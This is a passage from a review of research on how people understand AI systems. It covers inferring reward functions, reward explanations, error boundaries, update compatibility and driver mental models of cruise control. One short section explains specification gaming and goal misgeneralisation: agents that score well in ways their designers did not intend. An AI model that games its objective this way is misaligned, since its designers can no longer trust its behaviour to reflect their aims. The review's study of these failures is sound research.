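*Measures for explainable AI* recommends using more than one method because success at one task may not carry over to another. In one study it cites, people who drew better diagrams of a system weren't better at predicting what it would do. In another, people ran a simulated factory well although their understanding of it was limited and partly wrong.

These results make sense if the tests measure different parts of a mental model. Someone with a good functional model but no structural one might have learned from experience that a translation program often mistranslates jokes, and could predict its mistakes accurately without knowing how it works. Someone else could explain the program's design correctly and still not know which sentences it will get wrong. The first person would score better on a prediction test and the second on a teach-back test,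 but neither test would measure whether they know why the company built the program.

Even within one kind of test, an average score can hide differences between topics. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025), people predicted which questions a language model would fail, before and after lessons on its typical mistakes. Their predictions improved notably in some topics, including sociology and elementary maths, but got worse in four others.

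The joint performance of people and an AI is a poor substitute for a test of understanding. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* points out that an explanation can change joint accuracy by changing how much people trust the AI, even if they understand it no better. *Measures for explainable AI* suggests testing the mental models of 10 to 12 people and, if the results correlate with their performance, measuring only performance in later studies. With 12 people, though, a correlation must reach about .58 to be statistically significant at the usual threshold, so a sample this small can easily miss a real link or greatly overstate a weak one.

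## How can knowledge of a system's objective be tested?

To test whether people know a system's goal, researchers need a correct statement of that goal to compare answers with. For most products only the maker could provide one, but robotics and reinforcement learning are exceptions. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to collect points, and engineers write the formula that awards them. This formula, called the reward function, defines the agent's training objective exactly, so researchers can compare it with what a person believes the agent is trying to achieve.

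### What one manoeuvre reveals

The reward in these studies is usually a weighted sum of features. A feature is something measurable about the agent's behaviour, such as how long a trip takes, and its weight is the number of points that each unit adds or subtracts:

reward = w₁ × f₁ + w₂ × f₂ + …

Doubling all the weights would double every score without changing which option scores best, so people mainly need to know the ratios between the weights.

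Suppose a self-driving car loses points for delay and for crowding, a measure of how close it comes to other cars. A passenger thinks the car might use either of two formulas. Under the "hurried" formula, it loses two points for each second of delay and one for each unit of crowding. Under the "cautious" formula, it loses one point for each second of delay and two for each unit of crowding.

| Situation | Option | Delay | Crowding | Hurried score | Cautious score |
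|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joining a lane beside another car | Merge in front | 1 | 3 | −5 | −7 |
| Joining a lane beside another car | Merge behind | 3 | 1 | −7 | −5 |
| Slow lorry ahead, next lane empty | Change lanes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Slow lorry ahead, next lane empty | Stay behind it | 1 | 1 | −3 | −3 |

The passenger sees the car merge in front. If the car always took the option with the best score, this would rule out the cautious formula at once. A more forgiving assumption is that the car usually takes the better option but sometimes doesn't:

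P(option) = e^(its score) ÷ the sum of e^(score) over all the options

A hurried car then merges in front with probability e^(−5) ÷ (e^(−5) + e^(−7)) = 0.881, and a cautious car with probability 0.119. Bayes' rule gives the change in the passenger's beliefs:

odds afterwards = odds before × P(manoeuvre if hurried) ÷ P(manoeuvre if cautious)

If the passenger started with even odds, the odds that the car is hurried are now 0.881 ÷ 0.119 = 7.4 to 1, or an 88% chance. A second merge in front would raise the odds to about 55 to 1. A passenger who initially thought the car was four times as likely to be cautious as hurried would put the chance that it is hurried at 65% after the first merge.

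Now the car comes up behind a slow lorry and moves into the empty lane. Changing lanes saves time and gives the car more room, so it scores three points higher under both formulas. Both formulas give the move a probability of 0.953, so the ratio is 1. The passenger's odds therefore stay the same, however many times this happens.

### Choosing examples that reveal an objective

Computer scientists call inferring an objective from behavior inverse reinforcement learning, and they have used it to let robots work out what people want. In *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, Huang, Held and colleagues (2017) reversed the roles, aiming to have a simulated car teach people its reward function through examples of its driving.

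The car's formula weighted five features: distance to the other car, acceleration, changes in speed, turning, and distance from its target position. The team generated 21,216 traffic situations on a three-lane road. In many of them the two cars never got in each other's way, so the car's behaviour revealed little about the weights. A program therefore searched for the examples that would most increase a learner's belief in the correct weights.

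The choice of examples depends on what the program assumes about the learner. A learner who could do the calculation perfectly would need only one example, because the program could find a situation where every rival set of weights it considered would have produced a slightly different path. People can't see such small differences, so the team also tested several models of an imperfect learner. In the one that worked best, the learner rejects a set of weights only if those weights would have produced a visibly different path.

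After watching the examples, participants saw six new traffic situations. For each, they picked which of four paths best matched the car's driving style and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. A right answer added the confidence rating to their score, and a wrong answer subtracted it. Someone who guessed at random would average −0.5 per situation if they always rated their confidence 1, and −3.5 if they always rated it 7. Participants didn't have to state any weights, because Huang and colleagues think passengers need only a qualitative sense of the trade-offs.

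The first experiment included 161 people who passed an attention check. Those taught with the best imperfect-learner model did better than those who saw the single "perfect" example (p = .025). But they didn't do significantly better than 28 other people who saw eight randomly chosen situations (p = .23). The number of examples was almost unrelated to people's scores (r = .03).

People who had seen the car merge behind another car, but never in front, did worse on tests where it merged in front than people who had seen no merging at all. They seem to have concluded that the car always merges behind. When the team added examples of every strategy, the chosen examples worked better than the random ones, but the difference was barely significant (p = .049) and would not remain so after a correction for multiple comparisons.

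I would expect a learner who had inferred the trade-off to cope better than this with a strategy they hadn't seen. Huang and colleagues suggest that people may partly learn what the car does in each type of situation, without working out why. If so, people can score well on this test by remembering similar cases.

Later work has tried to correct such misunderstandings as they arise. Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024), in *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, tested people during the teaching, kept a running estimate of what each person believed, and used it to choose the next demonstration. This reduced the regret in people's test answers (the gap between the reward for the answer a person gives and the reward for the best answer) by 43% compared with a baseline.

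### Telling people the reward function

A simpler way to teach people the weights is to state them. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) gives a practical reason to do this. A person teaching a robot what they want can do so faster if they can see where the robot's current formula is wrong.

In *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022), Lindsay Sanneman and Julie Shah at MIT compared ways of explaining a system's reward. When the reward had more features, people understood it less well and reported a higher workload. Giving them the reward information directly worked at every level of complexity, but providing all or nearly all of it also raised their workload. The best alternative was abstraction, which replaces several features with a broader one. For example, a single penalty for "discomfort"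 could replace a car's penalties for hard braking, sharp turns and sudden acceleration. Abstractions also lowered people's workload in the more complex settings.

*Transparent Value Alignment* (Sanneman, 2023), a doctoral thesis that includes these experiments, adds that the abstraction has to suit the task and the user. For example, "discomfort" would be little use to an engineer who needs to know why the car brakes late. The abstractions in the earlier work were made by hand, and *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI* (Sanneman, Tucker and Shah, 2023) describes generating them automatically as an open problem.

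If people have just read the formula, asking them to repeat it is mostly a test of memory. Sanneman's thesis proposes four metrics for how closely a person's idea of the reward matches the agent's, a subject that Sanneman and Shah (2023), in *Validating metrics for reward alignment in human-autonomy teaming*, also took up. A factor analysis found that the metrics measure two things:

- **Feature alignment** is how similar the person's features and weights are to the agent's. A passenger could show it by saying that delay matters twice as much as crowding.
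- **Policy alignment** is how similar the choices are that the person and the agent would make. A passenger could show it by picking the merge that the car would pick.

A person can know a system's objective and still mispredict its behavior. For example, a passenger may know both weights in a car's objective but predict the wrong merge because they underestimate how long the car would have to wait to merge behind another vehicle.

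### Reward bars in a strategy game

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, compared information about an agent's rewards with information about its attention. They built a simple strategy game in which an agent had to attack one of four areas of a map each turn. The agent gained points for damaging enemies and lost points if it or its allies took damage.

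The 124 participants had no background in AI. Before each of 14 decisions, they predicted the agent's choice. Some then saw only what the agent did. Others also saw saliency maps (which highlight the parts of the input that most affected the agent's calculations), reward bars, or both.

Reward bars split up the total that the agent expects to earn from an action, now and in the future. If Q is the total and c stands for a type of reward, then

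Q(action) = the sum of Q_c(action) over all the types

Suppose the agent expects a total of 70 points from attacking a fort and 50 from attacking a tank. The totals show why it chose the fort but not what it gave up. The bars might show that the fort is worth +120 for damage to enemies and −50 for damage to allies, while the tank is worth +60 and −10.

At the end, participants described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions against a list of correct concepts. People who saw both reward bars and saliency maps scored significantly higher than those who saw neither (p = .005). People who saw only one of the two did not score significantly higher than those who saw neither. When the researchers pooled the groups, people who saw reward bars scored higher than those who didn't (p = .012), but the evidence that saliency maps helped was weaker (p = .086).

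The bars seem to have helped people most in understanding the agent's goal. Of the 46 people who mentioned that the agent was trying to maximise its score, 36 had seen the bars. So had all eight people who noticed what the team calls the agent's "paranoia". The agent had learned partly by making random moves, some of which hurt its own allies. It stopped making random moves after training, but even its estimates for attacks on enemies still included penalties for them. People could not have known this from the scoring rules alone.

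Prediction accuracy, by contrast, varied a lot from one decision to the next, and no group improved with practice. In three of the 14 decisions, the people with both explanations did worst and the people with neither did best. Some of those with both tried to account for everything on the screen, and the group ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups together. *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020) reports that having both explanations also placed a disproportionately high mental load on people.

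Part of the difficulty may be that reward bars explain one action at a time. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) calls them "local" explanations for this reason. Participants had to work out for themselves what 14 sets of bars had in common.

### Correcting a robot's reward

A robot that learns a reward function from people's demonstrations has to infer what they care about, and the same demonstrations can have more than one explanation. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) had people guide a robot arm by hand as it carried a mug across a table. If someone moves the mug past a laptop at widely varying distances, they may not care about the laptop, or they may care but have been concentrating on keeping the mug upright. The paper's model gives each feature, such as distance from the laptop,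 a weight for how much the person cares about it, and multiplies the weight's effect on a demonstration by the person's attention to that feature. If attention is zero, every possible weight fits the demonstrations equally well.

Twelve people gave a robot corrective demonstrations under three conditions: without guidance, after watching the robot act on what it had learned, and after a message naming the feature that the robot's data had left unclear. Everyone knew all four objectives of the task from the start. The quality of the learned reward, measured on a scale with a full range of 1, rose by 0.021 after the message. It fell by 0.018 without guidance and by 0.016 after people had watched the robot.

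Most of this gain came from how the learning program interpreted the new demonstrations, rather than from better demonstrations. The message indicated what people had been attending to, so the program treated the demonstrations that followed as mainly about the named feature. Without that adjustment, the learned reward got worse by 0.017 in this condition too. When the adjustment was applied in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant.

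Afterwards, people who had watched the robot often misidentified which feature was the problem, while a large majority of those who had read the message reported working on the right one. Watching the robot was a poor guide to what was wrong with its objective, even for people who knew what the objective should have been.

A follow-up study with another 12 people in *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) replaced the demonstrations with choices between two simulated paths. Naming the unclear feature again improved the learned reward (p < .001). People also found the questions easier to answer and said they understood the purpose better. But one participant was understandably unsure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others, because knowing that a weight is in doubt doesn't show what it should be. Neither study tested whether people could state the robot's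 reward function or predict its behaviour afterwards.

### Cases that separate rival goals

The main weakness of testing goal understanding by prediction is that people can be right for the wrong reason. In Anderson and colleagues' game, one participant who was given no explanations correctly predicted an attack, reasoning that the target had the lowest health of all the enemies. That rule failed in another decision, where 77% of participants were wrong, some of whom had picked an enemy tank because its health was lowest. In two other decisions, the agent attacked an enemy that was neither the strongest nor the weakest of its kind.

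A good test therefore needs cases in which rival goals lead to different actions. Suppose the car from the earlier example is hurried. One passenger thinks it is cautious, and another has seen it merge in front a few times and thinks it always does. The table adds a merge with a much smaller gap, where merging in front means a crowding of 6 instead of 3. The hurried formula gives −8 for merging in front and still −7 for merging behind, so even a hurried car merges behind.

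| Situation | Hurried (correct) | Cautious | Always pushes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow lorry, next lane empty | Changes lanes | Changes lanes | Changes lanes |
| Merge, small gap in front | In front | Behind | In front |
| Merge, tiny gap in front | Behind | Behind | In front |

On a test of 30 lorries, all three passengers would get full marks. On a test with ten cases of each kind, the passenger who knows the formula would get 30 and the other two would get 20 each. Those two would get different cases wrong, so researchers should report which cases people got wrong as well as how many.

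To build such a test, researchers can list rival goals, calculate what each would lead the agent to do, and keep the cases where the predicted actions differ. Listing the goals is the hard part. Huang and colleagues assumed that people already knew the relevant features, and participants in *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) learned the features from the researchers and had to infer only the weights. Nobody tells real passengers the features, so someone might believe that the car merges in front to save fuel, even though fuel isn't in the formula. Asking people to describe the goal in their own words first would show which rival goals to include.

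Wrong predictions don't always come from a wrong idea of the goal. In one of the game's hardest decisions, everyone who had seen only reward bars predicted wrongly, apparently because they didn't realise how much the agent's own health affected its choice. In the car test, researchers could reduce this problem by stating the delay and crowding for each option, so that any remaining mistakes would more likely be about the weights.

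Inferring goals from behaviour has the same difficulty. If the car merged in front because its sensors missed the other car, the manoeuvre is not evidence about its weights, yet a passenger who didn't know about the fault would become 88% sure that it was hurried. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* similarly argues that algorithms that infer rewards all rely on assumptions about how goals lead to behaviour, and that we shouldn't expect those assumptions to be exactly right. People therefore need some process understanding to learn a system's goal by watching it.

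### When nobody can write the objective down

Even when a reward function is written down, researchers can use it to check only people's answers about the training objective. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* that it is hard to tell whether a reward function correctly expresses what the people concerned want.

The agent may also have learned something other than what the formula was meant to teach. *Reward Function Design* discusses two versions of this problem. In specification gaming, the agent finds a way to score well that its designers didn't want. In goal misgeneralisation, it learns an aim that fits the training situations but produces the wrong behaviour in new ones. For example, a car trained only on roads where the fast lane was on the left might have learned to head left. In a country where the fast lane is on the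 right, a person who knew the formula would then predict the car's behaviour less well than someone who had watched it closely.

Nobody can write down the objective of some systems, such as a language model whose learned aims are unclear even to its makers. Researchers can't score feature alignment for these systems, because there are no agreed features or weights to compare with people's answers. They can still test people's predictions of what the system will do. They would list the goals that people attribute to the system, find requests where those goals imply different responses, and run the system many times on each request. They would then score the predictions against the recorded behaviour, as with the recipe assistant's choice between two equally suitable recipes.

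Such a test can show that one attributed goal predicts the system's behavior better than another on those requests, but not that the system was trained on that goal or that nobody will think of a better one.

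## Does knowing where an AI fails improve reliance on its advice?

A good score on a test of understanding has practical value only if people who score well also use the system better. The error boundary, which separates the cases an AI gets right from those it gets wrong, is a natural place to look for this link, because people who know where it lies also know when to ignore the AI. Experiments show that this knowledge can help, but mostly when the errors follow a simple pattern and people have a better answer to use instead.

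### When overriding pays

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, treat the user's mental model as a rule that marks each case "trust" or "do not trust". The error boundary is a second rule that marks each case by whether the AI's recommendation is right. The user does best when the two rules match. Matching them can be hard because the user and the AI may see different features of a case. For example, a doctor might know that a patient skips medication, which isn't in the records, while the AI has the latest test results.

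The error boundary differs from the decision boundary, which is where the AI's recommendation changes. For a loan program, the decision boundary separates the applicants it would accept from those it would refuse, while the error boundary separates those it judges correctly from those it misjudges.

Suppose an AI reads 100 forms, 30 of them handwritten. It gets 80 right, and all 20 of its errors are on handwritten forms. A user working alone gets 70% right, whether the forms are handwritten or not.

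| What the user does | Right answers from the AI | Right answers from the user | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Overrides the 30 handwritten forms | 70 | 21 | 91 |
| Overrides 30 typed forms | 50 | 21 | 71 |

The last two users both override the AI 30 times, yet one gets 20 more forms right than the other. The change from accepting everything is

gain = cases overridden × (user's accuracy on them − AI's accuracy on them)

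The AI is right on only a third of the handwritten forms, so overriding it on all 30 gains 30 × (0.70 − 0.33) = 11 correct answers. It is right on every typed form, so overriding it on 30 of them loses 9 correct answers. Even the user who scores 91 ignores ten correct recommendations, but this underreliance is worth accepting here.

The formula also shows that knowing where the AI fails is not enough. If the user also struggles with bad handwriting and gets only 9 of the 30 forms right, overriding the AI on those forms gives a total of 79 correct, one fewer than accepting all of its answers.

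### Which error boundaries can people learn?

Bansal and colleagues built a game to test whether people can learn an error boundary from experience. Online workers checked objects on an assembly line for defects, with recommendations from an AI called Marvin. The researchers set the right answers at random, so workers could not learn to spot defects themselves, but they could learn when to trust Marvin. Accepting a right recommendation earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one cost 16. A "compute" button always gave the right answer but earned nothing. Accepting a recommendation therefore paid off on average only where Marvin was right more than 80% of the time.

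On average, workers got closer to the best possible score as they played, though progress could be uneven. For one worker, Marvin erred on every small circle. She first learned to override its advice on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones. After learning to override those as well, she accepted its advice on a small red one again and lost. She realised that colour was irrelevant only after about 45 rounds.

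Workers earned more when Marvin erred on one kind of object, such as red squares, than when it erred on two, such as red squares and small circles. They generally earned less when the objects had more visible features, because there were more patterns to consider. But when the number of visible features was fixed, workers did better if the error pattern combined more of them, which Bansal and colleagues attributed to the errors being more specific.

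The consistency of Marvin's errors mattered even more. In some versions, Marvin erred on only 85% or 70% of the objects that fitted the pattern, and never on other objects. Workers still improved with practice, but in the 70% version, fewer than half of them accepted Marvin's advice in several rounds where it was right. Some of these rejections were probably sensible, since Marvin was sometimes right by luck on an object that fitted the pattern.

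Workers struggled most when Marvin was wrong about 85% of the objects inside the pattern and 15% of those outside it. The share who made the right choice stayed near 50%. The payoffs may partly explain this. Outside the pattern, accepting Marvin's advice earned an average of 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent, instead of the 4 cents it would earn if Marvin were never wrong there, so someone who pressed "compute" every time gave up very little.

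These results probably overstate people's ability to learn. Each version had 25 workers, and the researchers discarded the lowest-scoring quarter to exclude people who weren't trying. Some of them may have tried and failed to find the pattern.

### When an update moves the errors

A user who has learned an AI's error boundary can trust its advice in the wrong cases after an update, even one that makes the AI more accurate overall. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, give the example of a doctor who has learned over a year that a 95% accurate system is reliable for elderly patients. The developer replaces it with one that is 98% accurate but makes mistakes on elderly patients, and the doctor still trusts its advice for them.

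The same thing can happen with the forms. Suppose an update raises the AI's score from 80 to 85, but its 15 remaining errors are all on typed forms. A user who still overrides the AI on the 30 handwritten forms gets 21 of them right. The user accepts the AI's answers on the typed forms, and 55 of those are right. The total falls from 91 to 76, below the 85 the user would get by accepting every answer.

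Bansal and colleagues measure how far an update avoids this problem with a compatibility score:

compatibility = cases both versions get right ÷ cases the old version got right

Compatibility here is 65 ÷ 80 = 81%, which sounds harmless even though the user loses 15 right answers after the update. If the update had instead fixed five of the handwritten forms and introduced no new errors, compatibility would be 100% and the user's score would stay at 91.

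The team tested this in the assembly-line game. Halfway through 150 rounds, Marvin's accuracy rose from 80% to 85%. For some workers, the new errors were a subset of the old ones. For example, Marvin might have erred on all blue squares before the update and only on small blue squares after it. These workers earned more after the update. Other workers got an equally accurate version that made errors in new places, and they earned less than workers whose Marvin never improved.

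Ordinary training doesn't prevent such changes. The team trained programs to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The extra data improved every program, but compatibility scores ranged from 40% to 76%. Few real updates involve 25 times as much data, so these figures may exaggerate the usual disruption. Developers can reduce this disruption by penalizing the new version during training for errors on cases that the old version got right. Up to a point, this raised compatibility with little loss of performance.

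### Telling people where an AI fails

Developers can tell people where an AI fails instead of leaving them to discover it. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested short statements of how accurate an AI is on a particular kind of case, such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance".

The researchers assigned 225 people to one of three tasks. Within each task, some people worked alone, some saw an AI's answers, and some saw the answers plus the descriptions. Everyone judged 30 items. The AI, which the researchers simulated, was right on 19 of 20 ordinary items, but on only two of five items in one problem group and one of five in the other. Descriptions appeared only on the ten problem items.

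| Task | Problem groups | Effect of adding descriptions to the AI's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | Under 50 words; more than three exclamation marks | No significant change |
| Labelling satellite images | Clouds and glaciers; meadows and golf courses | No significant change |
| Naming birds | Two kinds of wren; two kinds of woodpecker | More accurate on the woodpeckers |

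The descriptions helped most clearly with the woodpeckers. People who saw only the AI's answers did worse on them than people with no AI, and the descriptions removed that harm. People could tell the two species apart, so once they knew that the AI couldn't, they could rely on their own better judgment.

People lacked this ability with the hotel reviews. They knew that the AI was probably wrong about a review but couldn't judge it well themselves. Because a review is either fake or genuine, they could still have reversed the AI's answer on every problem review. They would have got seven of those ten right, and 26 of 30 overall if they accepted the AI's other answers. The AI alone got 22 right, and people with descriptions averaged fewer than 22, so most evidently didn't use this strategy.

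Cabrera and colleagues also report that descriptions made people rely more on the AI for ordinary items, which had no warning. This is plausible, since a user who expects warnings can take their absence as a good sign. In this experiment the extra reliance was also appropriate, because the AI was right on 95% of those items. But the evidence for this effect is weaker than for the woodpeckers. On ordinary reviews, people with the AI alone beat people without it by about 13 or 14 percentage points, and people with descriptions beat them by about 20, but the difference between the two AI groups was not significant. Descriptions also produced a significant gain in overall accuracy only over having no AI.

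If the effect is real, incomplete descriptions could do harm. A user warned about woodpeckers but not about wrens might trust the AI more on wrens.

Descriptions made no significant difference to how much people said they trusted the AI, how helpful they found it or whether they would use it again. The descriptions appeared next to the items they applied to, so nobody had to remember them or recognise a problem case. The experiment is therefore a better test of timely warnings than of a remembered mental model.

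### Errors on easy and hard tasks

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* tested whether the kind of task an AI fails on changes how much people want to use it. The 577 participants first watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams from written requests. They saw it fail one, three or five times, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. They then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, where each success would earn them 50 cents. Under the bidding rules, the best strategy was to bid exactly what a chance was worth to them.

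Average bids were 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. Someone who expected the same success rate to continue, and cared only about average winnings, would have bid about 45, 35 and 25 cents. People bid less after more failures, but the drop was much smaller than the record seemed to justify. Their bids may also reflect doubts about themselves, because they now had to write the requests.

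Bids were hardly lower after failures on easy diagrams than after failures on hard ones (23 cents compared with 25, p = .161). Failures on easy diagrams did lower people's general expectations of AI slightly more (p = .036). These small differences fit poorly with Dreyfuss and Raux's finding that baffling errors put parents off a chatbot. One explanation in the 2026 paper is that people mind an odd error boundary less if they can see it clearly. For example, people rely on calculators without difficulty, even though calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and useless at conversation. In this experiment, a pattern of failing on simple diagrams may have been as easy to notice as a pattern of failing on complex ones.

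These are average bids, so they measure how much people wanted the tool in general. They don't measure whether people bid more on the diagrams it could handle, as knowing the error boundary should allow them to do.

### Drivers and cruise control

Some of the best evidence on how people act when their mental model is wrong comes from driving. Adaptive cruise control holds a car at a chosen speed and slows it to keep a set distance from the vehicle ahead. Its sensors can't handle every situation, so the driver must sometimes take over.

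Beggiato and Krems (2013), in *The evolution of mental model, trust and acceptance of adaptive cruise control*, studied how the first description drivers get of the system affects them later. In the experiment, which the dissertation *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes* describes, three matched groups of 17 people read different accounts of the same system, then drove the same 56 km of simulated motorway three times within six weeks. While driving, they did a visual side task, which the researchers used to measure awareness because a driver who expects trouble should do less of it.

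| Description | Side task in difficult situations | Trust and acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Reduced it as soon as such situations arose | Rose steadily |
| Left out the system's real problems | Reduced it only after meeting each problem once | Fell steadily and did not recover |
| Added problems that never occurred | Grew less wary from the second drive | Started lower, then rose steadily |

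All three groups' mental models moved towards that of the correctly informed group. The drivers who had heard nothing about the problems came to understand the system better and behave more cautiously around its limits, but trusted it less and less. The correctly informed drivers met the same problems but trusted the system more. Failures seem to reduce trust less when people expect them.

In a follow-up on real roads, 15 drivers read the manual and then drove the same route ten times in two months. Their trust and skill levelled off after five drives, or about three and a half hours. But in both studies, drivers tended to forget limits they had read about and never encountered. This is a serious safety problem because drivers are least likely to have encountered rare failures. The dissertation recommends that cars remind drivers of these limits from time to time.

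Other studies link better mental models to better reactions. For the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *The Impact of Driver's Mental Models of Advanced Vehicle Technologies*, researchers trained people to have a strong or weak mental model of adaptive cruise control, then tested them in a simulator with events the system ignored, such as a slow motorcycle ahead. Drivers with a strong understanding responded earlier when the system missed an object, according to *Understanding Adaptive Cruise Control*, a short account of the project. In *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control*, Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues (2015) found that users' mental models affected how they reacted when the system failed, but their trust in it did not. The study had only 26 participants, so it could easily have missed an effect of trust.

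A system's name and introduction can shift people's expectations of it. Autonomous Vehicle International describes an experiment in which 90 people drove the same vehicle. Half were told its system was called "AutonoDrive" and learned mainly about its capabilities. The rest were told it was called "DriveAssist" and learned more about its limits and their own responsibility. The first group was more confident afterwards, and some were overconfident.

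Teaching people a list of limits doesn't always help, however. DeGuzman and Donmez (2022), in *Drivers don't need to learn all ADAS limitations*, compared training on the limits of driver assistance systems with training on the driver's responsibility to stay alert. The two led to similar knowledge and similar intentions to rely on the systems. In a later simulator experiment, *Training benefits driver behaviour while using automation with an attention monitoring system* (2024), DeGuzman and colleagues report that drivers trained on responsibility took fewer long glances at a side task than the other groups when there was no sign of trouble ahead. Drivers trained on limits took over more slowly than untrained drivers.

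A driver who has learned a list of dangerous situations may relax in all the others, much as people may relax when an AI shows no warning. DeGuzman's dissertation (2023) raises the concern that there may also be too many limits to remember. In a survey from the dissertation, knowing the limits made no significant difference to trust or intended reliance among drivers who had used such systems. Drivers can also know a limit without applying it, because their general mental model may differ from the one they use while driving, as *From Concept to Action* (2024) points out.

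### Do trust scores or accuracy estimates go with behaviour?

Some people may have a rough idea of how accurate an AI is overall without knowing its error boundary. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) provides a test of whether this rough idea goes with better reliance. People judged whether each of 160 pairs of photos showed the same man or two different men, first alone and then with the verdict of a face recognition system. The researchers had told them that the system was over 99.9% accurate in earlier tests. It was right on every pair in the study, so the best policy was to always accept its verdict. People improved with the system's help, but nobody got every pair right.

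In one experiment, 56 people also estimated the system's accuracy and answered ten questions about trust in AI. The team measured adherence as the share of the possible improvement that a person achieved:

adherence = (accuracy with the system − accuracy alone) ÷ (1 − accuracy alone)

Someone who went from 70% to 85% would score 0.5. The table gives the correlations.

| | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with the system | Adherence |
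|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI | −.13 | −.08 | −.04 |
| Estimate of the system's accuracy | .33 | .38 | .22 |

Trust scores did not predict behaviour. The accuracy estimates did somewhat better, but a correlation of .38 accounts for only about 14% of the variation in people's results, and the correlation with adherence was not significant. Even the .38 may have little to do with reliance, because people who were good at matching faces scored well with or without help and also rated the system as more accurate, perhaps because they could see that it was right. After adjusting for people's accuracy without help, the correlation drops to about .20, which could be chance in a group this small.

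The trust questions may also have been too general. The team adapted them from a study of AI in policing, so a person could dislike that use of AI and still believe this system's verdicts. The title of a related 2024 paper states that trust in automation influences accuracy in face matching, so the null result may not hold for every measure of trust.

Success can also lead to better estimates of an AI's abilities. In *Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting*, people who won more often had better estimates of their AI partner's abilities. They may have won because they understood the AI, or they may have learned about it by winning.

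### When errors follow no visible pattern

Bansal and colleagues note that an AI's errors can look random because the AI uses features the user can't see, because its designers kept it simple and accepted errors in some borderline cases, or because the outcome itself is partly unpredictable. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little research has compared different patterns of errors, so most of what follows is based on arithmetic.

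If the form-reading AI's 20 errors were scattered evenly, it would be right on 80% of any group of forms. A user who is right on 70% should then accept all of its answers, since overriding it on any 30 forms would reduce the number of correct answers from 80 to 77.

Such a user can still gain from knowing their own strengths. Suppose the user's 70% comes from 38 right answers on 40 familiar forms and 32 on 60 unfamiliar ones. If the user overrides the AI on the familiar forms and accepts its advice on the others, they get 38 and 48 right, for a total of 86. That is more than either would get alone, even though the user doesn't know where the AI fails.

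An AI system can also show how certain it is about each case. In another of the face-matching experiments, people saw the system's similarity score for each pair, from 0 to 1, where a score above 0.5 meant a match. They changed their confidence less when the score was close to 0.5, while people who saw only "match" or "mismatch" changed it about equally for all pairs. The scores didn't improve people's overall ability to tell matches from mismatches, but they did make people less inclined to say "match". At a border, wrongly saying "match" is the more serious mistake. Since the system made no errors on these photos, the experiment couldn't show whether the scores help people catch its mistakes.

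Developers can also consider the error boundary when they choose between models. A user who is right on 70% of every kind of form would get at most 88 of the 100 forms right with an AI that is right on 88 and makes scattered errors. The same user would get 91 right with the less accurate AI that fails only on handwriting.

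## Does knowing how an AI works improve reliance on its advice?

People who learn from experience where an AI makes mistakes learn only about the kinds of cases they have met. Understanding how the AI works could help them anticipate mistakes in other cases. Someone who knows that a form-reading program learned from typed pages can expect trouble with handwriting before seeing the program make a mistake. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) recommends teaching people how AI systems work and what they can and can't do, so that people can better decide when to rely on them. In experiments, such teaching has improved people's knowledge of a system much more than their ability to notice its mistakes.

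### A music recommender

In *Tell Me More?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2012) taught people how a music recommender called AuPair worked, then let them use it as they liked for five days. Users started a personal radio station by naming an artist, then steered it by rating songs or adding guidelines, such as a strong preference for garage rock.

All 62 participants had a 15-minute tutorial on using AuPair, and 30 of them had another 15 minutes on how it chose songs. Those 30 learned, for example, that AuPair looked for similar artists by comparing the words people use to describe them, and that distinctive words counted for more than common ones, which makes "Merseybeat" a better guideline than "oldies".

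Everyone then answered six questions, each of which gave a goal and four possible actions. The score combined accuracy with confidence:

score = the sum of (correctness × confidence) over the six questions

Correctness was 1 or −1, and confidence ranged from 1 to 4 depending on how many options the person could rule out. Someone sure of every answer would score 24 if all were right and −24 if all were wrong.

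The people who had learned how AuPair worked scored higher on a test of their understanding straight after the tutorial (p = .004) and again five days later (p < .001). Neither group's score changed significantly in between, so using the recommender taught people little about how it worked. But the group without the extra lesson grew more confident in their account of how it worked, from 4.5 to 5.25 out of 7. That was almost as high as the other group's confidence (5.3), although their test scores were still lower.

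This study only weakly supports the claim that better mental models make people more satisfied with a system's output, though *From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026) cites it as evidence for that claim. Satisfaction with the playlists did not differ significantly between the groups (p = .129), and people with higher final scores were not significantly more satisfied (p = .272). Those whose scores improved most over the five days tended to be more satisfied, but this link just missed significance (p = .053) and accounted for only 6% of the variation. The causation could also run the other way, since people who enjoy a service may pay more attention to how it responds.

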